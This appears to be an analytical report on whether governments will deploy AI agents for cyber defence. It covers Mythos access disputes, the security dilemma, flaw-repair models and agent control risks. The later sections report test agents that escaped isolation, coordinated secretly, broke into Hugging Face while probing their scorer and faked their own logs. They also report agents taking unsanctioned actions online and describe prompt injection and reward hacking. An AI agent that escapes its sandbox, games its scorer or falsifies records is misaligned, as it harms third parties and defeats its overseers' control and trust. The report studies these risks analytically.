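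The Pentagon also found Claude hard to give up. It allowed six months to remove the model, and a month after the ban it was still using it in its bombing campaign in Iran, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. The Wall Street Journal reported that Claude helped identify targets. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day, with a human still involved. The best-documented operational use of an advanced model by any government was therefore offensive. Military staff clearly relied on Claude in their daily work, but it's unclear how far it acted as an agent.

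### Who could use Mythos

Stronger evidence for the prediction comes from the release of Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a company. Anthropic judged the model's ability to find and exploit flaws too dangerous for a public release. On 7 April 2026 it gave access to a group of defenders through Project Glasswing. The group included Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, according to Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion* (2026). About 40 organisations had access at first, but Anthropic named only 12.

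The National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts American electronic spying and protects government networks, was reportedly one of the others with access to Anthropic's Mythos model. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which had just blacklisted Anthropic. Business Today's *Despite blacklist, NSA is reportedly using Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that nobody outside the agency knew how it was using the model. Britain had access through AISI.

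Other American officials wanted Mythos too. The White House was discussing its use in government within ten days of the release, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Around the same time, the federal chief information officer told Cabinet departments that his office was preparing safeguards so they could begin using it, but he spoke of "potentially releasing a modified version" and gave no date, according to The News International's *White House to give US agencies access to Anthropic AI, report says*. Adoption was slow. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) found in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* that agency technology leaders still lacked clear directions in June on how to get the model and use it on their networks.

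The same government tried to limit other organisations' access to Mythos. The White House objected when Anthropic proposed admitting about 70 more organisations, bringing the total to roughly 120, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials had security concerns and reportedly feared that more users would leave too little computing power for the government. The expansion would have included organisations in Japan, according to Newsquawk's *Anthropic looks to give more companies and organizations access*, which cites the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. Three Japanese banks reportedly gained access later. About 200 firms had access by early June, according to Fortune (2026), so the White House either dropped its objection or failed to prevent the expansion.

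On 12 June, the US government issued an export order that led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026) gives two reasons for the order. Amazon and other companies had reportedly warned the government that users could get around the models' safeguards, and officials were concerned that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5.

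Parts of the US National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5 amid Anthropic's supply-chain dispute, according to DiMolfetta (2026). On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore the model to more than 100 American institutions, including some federal agencies.

OpenAI restricted its models in a similar way. Also on 26 June, at the government's request, it postponed the full release of GPT-5.6 and limited the model to a small group of vetted partners, whose details it had passed to the authorities, according to LB.ua's *Влада США дозволила Anthropic надати доступ до потужної ШІ-моделі Mythos 5* (2026), which relays Reuters. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September, it said it planned to widen access and loosen the model's cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. This plan does not show that any government had begun to rely on the model.

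G7 members have discussed a scheme for "trusted partners". Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) predicts that this will increase fears of a cybersecurity gap between countries with access and those without.

The Mythos episode fits the prediction well in one respect, since American officials pursued a model for defence even though their own government had declared its maker a security risk. It also shows that counting only deployments would be misleading, because Japan's limited access in the spring reflected American policy more than Japanese demand for the model.

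### Britain, Ukraine and Israel

Britain has run pilot projects that helped to patch flaws in government systems. AISI's access to Mythos is weaker evidence of defensive use, because the institute tests models rather than using them to defend networks.

Much of Britain's new spending on military AI is for other purposes. According to *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026), a government plan allocates more than $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030. On 24 August Britain became the first foreign partner to get access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, which will let it train military AI on battlefield data. A month later Britain announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy. Cole and Wilkinson warn that Britain will remain dependent on American technology, and report that some in Westminster fear a "kill switch". The export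 order of June makes that fear reasonable.

Ukraine's labs grew out of a war in which both sides use AI heavily. In July 2026 a Russian drone operating without human involvement killed three Ukrainian civilians, reportedly the first documented case of its kind in Ukraine. Israel reportedly used an AI system called Lavender to help select targets in Gaza. Human rights organisations accuse Israel of knowingly causing thousands of civilian deaths, partly by using Lavender. Israel denies the allegations.

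These cases suggest that states at war will use AI even when its errors can kill. But guiding a drone to a target or scoring people as possible targets is very different from the work of a researcher with a doctorate, so neither use is evidence that Ukraine, Russia or Israel uses expert-level agents for defence or is close to doing so.

### China

There is much less public evidence about China. Anthropic says a Chinese state group used its coding agent in a 2025 hacking campaign. If that is right, the group has used an agent in real operations, but for spying. In October 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese military bodies had issued about a dozen tenders that year that mentioned DeepSeek models. A tender is a firmer step than asking for a system, but it comes before a signed contract.

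The Chinese government has been more open about controlling AI at home. In spring 2026 it began its annual Qinglang campaign, which that year targeted AI misuse such as fraud against consumers (The Next Web, *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*, 2026). The campaign reveals little about Chinese defence, because a government can restrict AI for its citizens while its armed forces adopt it.

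Chinese ministries can also run Chinese open-weight models without asking a foreign company or government, so their interest may not produce the kind of requests and refusals that make Japan's interest visible.

### Australia's response

Australia at first chose light regulation. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 dropped an earlier proposal for mandatory safeguards and relied on existing laws and a new safety institute with A$30 million and no legal powers, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*.

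The government changed course after an OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare data portal. On 10 November 2026 it announced that it would legislate for mandatory protections and set up a regulator to enforce them. Companies that offer the most advanced models in Australia would have to:

- keep their models secure throughout development and use;
- identify and manage serious risks;
- allow independent evaluation;
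- report incidents quickly to the government;
- publish safety and security frameworks;
- respond when standards change.

The government has not yet published a draft law, set a starting date or decided which models the rules will cover (Piper Alderman, *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI*, 2026). It has accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident, including one to consider changing the criminal law. A suggested offence would apply to companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from doing harm.

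None of the six duties requires the government to run its own agents, but the same ministers argued for doing so. Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs and cyber security, said that people who want to harm Australia have the latest technology and that "we need to make sure we have the same, or better", according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. He also wants the government to use AI to find flaws before others do.

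In October, the Australian government took down several of its websites for urgent repairs after foreign researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Burke's department has now ordered that systems across government be checked by March 2027 for weaknesses that agents could exploit.

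Australia's defence minister, Richard Marles, said the country cannot run away from AI (The Straits Times, *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards*, 2026). On 24 November, foreign minister Penny Wong listed AI among Australia's main foreign policy challenges and warned that it makes foreign interference faster, cheaper and harder to detect (UA.News, *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security*, 2026).

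Frightened by an AI agent, the Australian government first moved to regulate AI companies and inspect its own networks. This is a counterexample to the strong version of the prediction, that fear of exposure pushes governments straight into deployment. It is still consistent with a weaker version, because Australian ministers treat regulation as a condition for using AI, not a substitute for it.

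### The countries compared

| Country | System | Stated purpose | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | GenAI.mil | Unclassified office work | Routine use, mostly as a chat assistant |
| United States | Claude on classified networks | Intelligence and military operations | Routine use, followed by an order to remove it |
| United States | Army cyber agent | A cyber task that the Army has not described | Trial |
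| United States | Thunderforge | Military planning and simulation | Trial, possibly more |
| United States | Agent Network | Options for commanders, including targets | Trial at most |
| United States | Mythos at the NSA | Undisclosed | Reported use, partly interrupted |
| Britain | Pilot projects | Finding and patching flaws in government systems | Trial |
| Britain | Mythos at AISI | Testing the model | Access for evaluation only |
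| Japan | Mythos | Cyber defence | Request; three banks reportedly admitted |
| China | DeepSeek models | Various military tasks | Tenders |
| Ukraine | Avengers AI Labs | Training military AI on battlefield data | In operation, but not an agent |
| Israel | Lavender | Identifying targets | Reported wartime use, but not an agent |
| Australia | No agent programme announced in November 2026 | Ministers want to find flaws before attackers do | Regulation first |

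The table is stronger evidence that governments would seek agents for defence than that they would deploy them. Britain has publicly described trials for defence, and the United States may have run one with its Army agent. The NSA may have gone further. No government in the table openly makes routine use of agents to protect its networks. The table also covers only a handful of countries, most of them rich or at war, which is too few to count as "many governments".

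The low count is weak evidence against the prediction, because governments have had little time to act. Mythos appeared in April 2026, and before then agents could do much less for a defender. A ministry that decided to act that month and needs three years to adopt a new system would not finish until 2029. A count that was still low at the end of the decade would be stronger evidence.

Motives are harder to judge, because a government that wants to get ahead will buy many of the same agents as one that is afraid of falling behind. Burke's remarks suggest a fear of being left exposed, but American officials talk about advantage at least as often. One told Vincent that the Pentagon wanted to deploy AI "faster than our adversaries can adapt".

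### What secrecy hides

The Pentagon added new products to its contracts with AI companies after 2025, but the government redacted their descriptions in the released documents, so outsiders can't tell how many are defensive. The Pentagon has not published its new targeting doctrine. Australia has released the recommendations of its review but not the full report, apparently for national security reasons.

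AI suppliers may not know how a military has used their tools. According to The Intercept, Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the American military had used the company's tools in a strike that killed about 120 children at an Iranian school, and he said he didn't know.

Secrecy probably makes defensive deployment look rarer than it is. A spy agency that uses agents to search its own networks has good reason not to announce it, since attackers would then know what to expect. Secrecy can also hide failures, because an office that tries an agent and drops it will not publicise that, though it might have presented the result at a conference if the agent had saved 85 hours. Published successes are therefore a poor guide to how well agents work for the governments that try them.

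The public record also covers the United States better than China or Russia. Much of what the public knows about the United States came out because The Intercept sued for documents, Anthropic took the government to court, and officials talked to journalists. Few of these things are likely to happen in China or Russia. Either country could be using agents to defend many of its government networks without outsiders knowing enough to add it to the table.

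## Whether defensive deployment can be told from preparation for attack

Governments keep most of what their agents do secret, so a neighbour may learn only that a rival has acquired powerful agents. The rival may want them to repair its tax office's software or to find a way into the neighbour's power grid, and the same model can do both. If the neighbour assumes the worst and acquires agents too, the rival will have the same doubts about them.

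Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) is the standard account of this problem, known as the security dilemma. It contrasts states with a householder, who can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone except burglars. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy that large could also raid foreign coasts and cut off foreign trade. Other countries were vulnerable to it even if British leaders wanted only to protect their ships.

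The dilemma is worse for states that might fall to a surprise attack, because they can't wait to see what a rival does and have to act on the first ambiguous sign. Jervis thinks its severity also depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and whether an observer can tell preparations for one from preparations for the other.

### Jervis's two questions

Whether attack or defence has the advantage depends partly on whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each extra dollar a rival spends on forces that could attack. It also depends on whether a state with a given set of forces does better to strike first or to wait. Jervis expects cost to matter most in arms races and timing to matter most in crises.

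Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define the balance purely by cost, as what an attacker must spend on forces to take territory divided by what the defender has spent. If an attacker needs $3 million of forces to overcome $1 million of defences, the ratio is three. They were answering critics who said that the balance had no agreed definition and could not be measured. Measuring it is even harder for software, because there is no territory to take and the price of an attack can more than halve from one AI model to the next, as it did on AISI's Zero Energy range.

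Leaders have often misjudged the balance between offence and defence. In 1914, European leaders thought striking first would bring a large benefit, but trenches and machine guns overwhelmingly favoured the defence. After the war, Britain and France expected defence to keep its advantage and took a more relaxed military posture, while Germany looked for ways to break through.

If attacking and defending forces look different, peaceful states can recognise one another, and an aggressor gives warning because it has to build weapons that a peaceful state wouldn't want. But many weapons serve both purposes. Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles could only hit Israeli aircraft that came within range, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. Jervis suggests, as a rough guide, that forces that cannot move, such as forts, are defensive, and that weapons that depend on surprise are almost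 always offensive.

Putting the two questions together gives four situations:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Observers cannot tell attack from defence** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm and act like aggressors | A security dilemma, but states can often all be safe enough |
| **Observers can tell them apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible and others get warning of it | Doubly stable |

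Europe before 1914 came close to the doubly dangerous situation. Jervis thinks most periods of history have been less dangerous, because defence had the advantage, even though it was hard to distinguish from attack.

### Where the uses of agents fit

A government that uses expert-level agents to repair its own software gains no power to reach into another country, so the repair is defensive. The search for flaws is more ambiguous, because rival governments run much of the same commercial software. A government that finds flaws in a common operating system learns what to fix and also how to break into foreign networks. Outsiders can't watch the search, but they can often see the result. If the government tells the software's makers what it has found, they publish patches that everyone can install. If it says nothing, a rival can't tell whether the government is slowly fixing the flaws or saving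 them for an attack.

An agent that watches its owner's networks is closer still to a fort, since its job doesn't take it outside them. As long as it has access only to its owner's machines, it poses little direct threat even to a rival that misunderstands its purpose. How it was trained may matter more, because a state that trains defending agents against attacking agents that are also learning will also own a well-practised attacker. In experiments by Oesch and colleagues, attacking and defending agents took turns retraining against each other, and each learned to cope with the other's improvements.

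Jervis calls missile warning systems purely defensive because they don't make a first strike easier. This is true of an agent that checks whether a flash in a satellite image is a launch, but not of one that follows mobile launchers or submarines to spot preparations for a launch, because a commander could use the same information to target them. Jervis saw the same difficulty in anti-submarine warfare. A state could reassure its rival by giving up the means to hunt missile submarines, but might still want to study hunting methods to find out whether its own submarines were safe.

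A spy agency might also send AI agents into a rival's military networks to learn of an attack in advance. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, points out that a state can enter a network for defensive reasons and later use that access to attack. The access is useful only while the rival doesn't know about it, so it also fails Jervis's test of surprise. A rival that discovers the agent has to consider that it might delete files later, even if it has only read them so far.

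If attack has the advantage in cyber operations, entering a rival's networks and secretly searching for flaws both fall into what Jervis calls the "doubly dangerous" situation. A state that publishes its repairs and monitors its own networks can show that it is defending itself, though it may still be attacked. These two uses would become "doubly stable" if the advantage passed to defence. Launch warning is already more stable in Jervis's framework, which treats secure second-strike forces on both sides as equivalent to an advantage for defence.

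### What happens when both sides search harder

Agents would let both attackers and defenders do far more work, and it isn't obvious which side that helps. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) find that extra investment on both sides can favour attack at first and defence later. In their first example, a ground invasion, a defender with few troops has to leave parts of the front thinly held, and an attacker can mass its forces there. As both armies grow, the attacker at first breaks through in greater strength. But only so many troops can usefully fight in one place, and once the defender has filled the whole front, the attacker has no weak point to exploit.

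Unknown software flaws are similar to gaps in a front. Suppose a program has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them, and the defender finds and repairs D. If they search independently, the defender will on average have repaired a fraction D/N of the attacker's finds, which leaves the attacker with

A × (1 − D/N)

If an attacker and a defender independently find the same share s of a program's N flaws, and the defender repairs the ones it finds, the attacker can expect to have N × s × (1 − s) flaws left to use. In a hypothetical program with 1,000 flaws, that is 250 when each side finds half of them but only about 48 when each finds 95%, because the defender has repaired nearly everything the attacker found.

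This result depends on repair. If the defender repairs only a share r of the flaws it finds, the number open to attack is N × s × (1 − r × s):

| Share of the flaws that each side finds | Open if the defender repairs all it finds | Open if it repairs 70% | Open if it repairs 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 93 | 96 |
| 50% | 250 | 325 | 400 |
| 70% | 210 | 357 | 504 |
| 95% | 48 | 318 | 589 |
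| 100% | 0 | 300 | 600 |

If the defender leaves 30% of the flaws it finds unrepaired, raising both sides' detection rate from 50% to 95% only reduces the number of flaws open to attack from 325 to 318. If the defender repairs half or fewer, every improvement in detection that both sides share gives the attacker more flaws to exploit.

The model leaves out the possibility that attackers and defenders who use the same AI system will find many of the same flaws, which Garfinkel and Dafoe show would help the defender. If both found exactly the same flaws and defenders repaired 70% of them, 150 would stay open at 50% detection and 285 at 95%. Both numbers are lower than in the table, but better detection now leaves the defender worse off. The model also assumes that programmers add no new flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect automated searching to favour defence decisively only if defenders can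 find most of their flaws faster than new ones appear.

More investment doesn't help defenders in every field. Suppose a defender fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping its target. On average, one missile in ten gets through, so an attack with a thousand missiles lands 100. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender could put enough interceptors in the sky to block every path, because the interceptors would get in one another's way. Cheaper manufacturing on both sides could therefore leave a ship or a city worse off.

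### Flaws found and repaired in 2026

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the first large test of how quickly software flaws can be fixed once they are found. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that by late May Anthropic and its partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and counted 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of them serious. Anthropic and six security firms checked 1,752 of the serious ones and confirmed more than 90%.

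Some companies repaired their own products quickly. Mozilla patched 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*. That was more than ten times as many as an older Claude model had found in a comparable scan of an earlier version. According to the same article, Claude Security, a related Anthropic product that proposes patches, led to 2,100 repairs in its first three weeks. Microsoft has said its patch releases will keep growing for some time, apparently because of what Mythos found, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Mythos has already found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities*.

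Open-source projects have found it much harder to keep up, and some maintainers reportedly asked Anthropic to slow down. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which supplies information on software flaws, has followed the ledger in which Anthropic records its findings. The September figures below come from Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), and the November figures come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

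| | 8 September | 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| Findings that Anthropic reports | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Findings listed publicly | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | about 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |

In two months Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded 15 more fixes. Fewer than 0.6% of all its findings were marked as fixed by November, but that understates maintainers' performance, because they can't repair flaws nobody has told them about. It is fairer to count only the flaws marked as reported to maintainers. The September ledger listed 2,096 of these, about ten for each one fixed. Even this comparison may miss some repairs, because Anthropic published the ledger in May and did not update it until shortly before Garrity's September count, so its entries can be months out of date.

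Maintainers also have to work out which reports deserve attention. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports because they didn't describe real vulnerabilities. Anthropic claims that 94.2% of its findings are correct. If curl's experience is common, sorting reports could take up much of the time that volunteers have for fixing flaws.

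Mozilla seems close to the illustration's column in which the defender repairs everything, while the repair rate for open-source projects is so far well below 40%. Many of their repairs may just be late, but a late repair doesn't help if an attacker finds the flaw first. TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws* reports that Anthropic itself warned of new risks while flaws are "being rapidly discovered and slowly patched". Governments can't avoid the problem by fixing only their own code, because they also depend on software that volunteers maintain.

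Two facts reduce the concern about attackers exploiting newly found software flaws. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of such flaws to Anthropic, and knew of attackers exploiting only two of them. Anthropic also restricted access to Mythos, which gave defenders a head start. If defenders find 950 of 1,000 flaws and repair 70% of those, attackers who find only 200 would have about 67 unrepaired flaws to exploit, compared with 318 if they also found 950. Defenders would lose that advantage as attackers obtained equally good models, so they need to use the head start to make repairs.

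At least for shared open-source software, the evidence from 2026 fits the early part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern, in which more effort helps attackers. The later part, in which more effort helps defenders, could still come. Finding flaws was once the slow part of the work, and agents made it fast within a year or two. They might do the same for sorting reports and testing patches.

### The case that AI will favour defence

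The engineer Eric Drexler expects AI to give states a way out of the security dilemma. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, he argues that advanced AI could produce large numbers of defensive systems that rivals can verify as defensive. Every state could then become safer without threatening the others.

Drexler expects AI to make this possible in stages. Provably secure software comes first, because AI is already improving quickly at writing code and proving theorems. Ways for rivals to check on each other without exposing sensitive details come next, followed by a great increase in manufacturing. Large-scale deployment of defensive systems comes last because it depends on all of these. He thinks a period of competition in offensive weapons may come before it.

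Provably secure software would avoid much of the repair problem. Programmers would write code together with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification, so there would be fewer flaws to find. But a proof can't rule out dangers that the specification omits, and governments would have to replace decades of older code. Drexler's argument is a good reason to hope for a safer world eventually, but expert-level agents come near the start of his sequence, so states would have to get through the more dangerous years first.

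A gradual move towards defence might not make states steadily safer either. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when attack has a moderate one, since deterring attack then takes heavy armaments and any wars are large. If attack has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and less costly. The model concerns arms and wars, so it may not apply to network intrusions, which states carry out in peacetime.

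In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps wants governments to use AGI to simulate crises, for example to predict how a blockade would affect a country's politics or how a rival would interpret a military exercise. Rivals might misread each other less often if their simulations gave similar answers. Her case for shortening the uncertain years before AGI also assumes that governments can see signs of progress, such as test results and the scale of training.

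Kreps recognises that a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it, and that errors in a simulation could build up over a chain of decisions. In the same collection, Miles Brundage thinks fast competition makes companies and countries cut corners on safety. The editors add that competitive pressure might make openness less likely.

Another problem with Kreps's proposal is that test results can show what a rival's agents can do, but not what the rival is using them for. AISI's Zero Energy results were public, but they did not indicate whether any government would use those models to fix its own networks or to attack someone else's. Better predictions could even help an aggressor work out how far it could go before its rival fought back.

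### The case that purposes will be hard to read

Hickey worries that civilian and military uses look alike for foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt for many tasks. A model that optimises deliveries for a shop can also plan supply routes for an army. He thinks observers have to settle whether a system is civilian or military before they can ask whether it is for attack or defence. Some parts of AI development, such as data centres, are neither offensive nor defensive weapons, so they don't fit Jervis's categories.

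Hickey judges how easily outsiders could distinguish the two uses at each stage of development. They could learn almost nothing from algorithms and little from data. Computing power is slightly more informative because chips are physical and governments can track them. Software in use is easier to classify, and military hardware is easiest of all. These are Hickey's own judgments, but they suggest that agents for cyber defence will be harder to classify than missiles or aircraft, because an agent needs no special hardware. Its owner can also change its purpose quickly, since adapting an existing model to a new task (fine-tuning) needs far less data than training it did.

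The American missile defence system Aegis shows how a limited system can reassure a rival. According to Hickey, Vladimir Putin supported its deployment in the Black Sea in 2009 because it would do little against Russian missiles, and this helped the United States to show that its concern was Iran. A general model that learned to predict the paths of short-range missiles might also work for long-range ones, which would make a limited purpose harder to demonstrate. But the interceptors' range would still be limited. A rival can therefore be more confident that an agent's purpose is limited if the agent controls fixed equipment than if it exists only as software.

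Hickey also suggests that AI could make other states easier to understand, since the same models can sort through satellite images and other records to separate civilian activity from military activity. They help overall only if they improve analysis more than they add to false information. But analysts may have very little to examine when agents operate inside a closed network.

### Which uses threaten others least

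A simple calculation shows how much a rival could learn from each use. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is preparing to attack. The other numbers are invented too:

| What the government observes | Chance that a peaceful rival would do this | Chance that an aggressor would do this | New estimate that the rival is preparing to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival searches for software flaws | 90% | 95% | 21% |
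| The rival gets most of the flaws it finds patched publicly | 60% | 10% | 4% |
| The rival's agent is inside military networks | 30% | 90% | 43% |

Learning that a rival searches for software flaws reveals almost nothing about whether it is preparing an attack, because nearly every capable state would search for them. Published patches are much more reassuring, but an aggressor could publish most of its findings and keep the few best for an attack. If aggressors did this half the time, seeing patches would lower the estimated probability that the rival is preparing an attack only to about 17%.

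The least threatening uses of AI agents are detecting missile launches and monitoring a state's own networks, because neither requires access to a rival's systems. Repairing software is nearly as safe if the government reports the flaws it finds, and it can also protect rivals that use the same programs. Searching for flaws and keeping them secret is much more threatening. The most threatening uses are tracking a rival's nuclear launchers and entering its military networks, even if the government only wants warning of an attack.

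Even defences that could do a rival no harm by themselves can give it good reason to worry if their owner also has the means to attack. Germany's foreign minister said in 1936 that once his country had fortified its western border, the states of central Europe would realise that France could no longer come to their aid. A state that secured its own networks might likewise feel freer to attack those of others.

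A government could get a great deal of protection from the less threatening uses, but it may want to go further. An agent inside a rival's command network might give earlier warning than any satellite. Oesch and colleagues warn that if attacking agents can invent new methods within minutes, defenders may feel they have to seek out and break into the attackers' systems. A state that did so would be using the same methods as an attacker, so its rivals would have little reason to treat it as a defender.

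## The danger of agents their owners do not fully control

A government can't be sure that its agents will do what it wants, and its rivals have to guess what that is. An agent with enough access to defend a radar network also has enough access to damage it. This risk is the main drawback of deploying agents for defence, and the attacks they prevent have to outweigh it.

### Error, manipulation and unintended goals

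An **ordinary error** is a mistake in work that the operators asked for. An agent might mistake a large backup for stolen data leaving the network and cut the connection. Staff would probably notice quickly, because something would stop working. The error would be unrelated to an enemy's plans, so it would not necessarily come at the worst moment.

An adversary can choose when to manipulate an agent, so manipulation is more likely to come at the worst moment. An attacker might hide instructions in an email or file that the agent will read, telling it to treat certain traffic as harmless. Rendall and colleagues cite extensive evidence that leading AI systems are vulnerable to clever manipulation. If a ministry runs 500 copies of one model, the same trick may work on all of them, and the ministry may not notice because none of the agents would raise an alarm.

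An agent may also **pursue something its operators did not intend**, even without an adversary's interference. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, which rewards a proxy for what people want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to get the reward. If a ministry rewarded an agent for having few open alerts, the agent could score well by switching off the sensors that raise them. It might also leave the ministry's networks to look for something it needed. Such behaviour becomes loss of control if the operators can't readily stop it.

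A safeguard against one of these failures may not work against the others. Suppose an agent makes a harmful mistake in one action out of 1,000, and a second agent that checks its work misses one mistake in ten. If their mistakes are independent, only one action in 10,000 does harm. But if both run the same model, a file that fools one will probably fool the other. And if the first agent is doing something its operators did not intend, the checker may join in.

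### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, running GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model it did not intend to release. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another. The agents got past both barriers and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

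The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and written reasoning. About 1,200 agents had found a way to leave messages for one another, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

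Many of the agents had tasks that unintended faults in the test had made impossible. They had worked out how to produce the flags without exploiting anything, but their reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained improperly. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, largely to find out how this scorer worked rather than to steal answers, but OpenAI had not set up such a check.

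According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 server workers in Hugging Face's live systems, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

METR found that of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined it, although they acknowledged in their reasoning that it was outside their task and unethical. A few refused, and one called the work "clearly infrastructure hacking", according to an article in War on the Rocks. A defence ministry could not count on copies of such a model to restrain one another.

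Some agents also tampered with the records of their own actions. At least 20% of the agents in METR's sample showed an interest in doing so, and about 7% of the records contained some faked entries. All the fakes METR found were small tests, and the agents reasoned about fooling the scorer, not people. But a ministry would rely on the same kind of record to find out what its agents had done.

METR's investigation had limits. OpenAI set the dates, agreed the seven questions with the researchers beforehand, and could redact non-public information from the report. The researchers had to use AI, which they describe as often unreliable, to read most of the roughly 1,300 very long records, and they could not run the research model themselves. The agreed scope did not cover whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

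OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) stresses that the models were operating under reduced safeguards, and its technical report argues that the monitoring in OpenAI's public products would have flagged the attack. These points are a good reason not to expect the same behaviour from an ordinary office assistant. They are less reassuring about a defence agency, which might want the safeguards off, as OpenAI did, because safeguards stop a model from using its full ability to find and exploit flaws.

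### Unsanctioned actions in Britain and Australia

AISI had a similar accident the same month. In 10 of its 122 runs of a cybersecurity test, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, and AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

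Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the test involved seven models, but 17 of the 19 actions came from runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent behaved in a sustained and possibly deceptive way towards a software maintainer, who rejected its code. AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

About 8% of runs went wrong, but that rate would be a poor forecast for a defence network. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI had disabled some safeguards, deliberately given the agents internet access and not told them explicitly what they must not do online. Clearer instructions might have prevented some of the actions, but perhaps not the attack on Hugging Face, because those agents recognised in their reasoning that it was out of bounds.

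The OpenAI agent that broke into the data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, matters here because the victim was a state. Australia and the United States are allies, and the Australian government responded with plans for regulation. A government that already expected an American attack might have mistaken the same intrusion for one. The case is little help in estimating how often agents do such things, because the full review is still unpublished.

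### How an accident could look like an attack

An agent that breaks into a network leaves much the same traces as a human hacker, because it does much the same things. The victim can see which machines the intruder reached and perhaps where the connection came from, but not whether anyone ordered the break-in.

An agent's owner may not know that it has attacked someone. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems only on 19 July and connected it with Hugging Face the next day. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. If someone had accused OpenAI on 17 July, it could have denied the attack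 in good faith.

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to identify its own agents. By comparison, the Cuban missile crisis lasted 13 days. Working out why agents misbehaved takes longer. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

Such an accident might make a crisis worse. For example, two nuclear powers, A and B, might be in a dispute over an island, with some forces on alert on both sides.

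1. A's defence ministry has agents that investigate suspicious software. One of them can't finish its task without a file that it expects to find on a foreign server.
2. The agent gets into the server, which belongs to a contractor that maintains B's early-warning radars. Other copies follow, and one of them disrupts the contractor's systems. A radar goes offline.
3. B's analysts trace the intrusion to A's military network. They know that a state planning a first strike would want to blind their radars.
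4. B demands an explanation. A's leaders check with their commanders, find that nobody ordered an attack, and deny it.
5. B's leaders see a denial that they believe to be false. They send mobile missile launchers out of their bases so that a strike can't destroy them.
6. A's satellites detect the launchers moving. A doesn't know about the radar, so it has no innocent explanation and raises its own alert.
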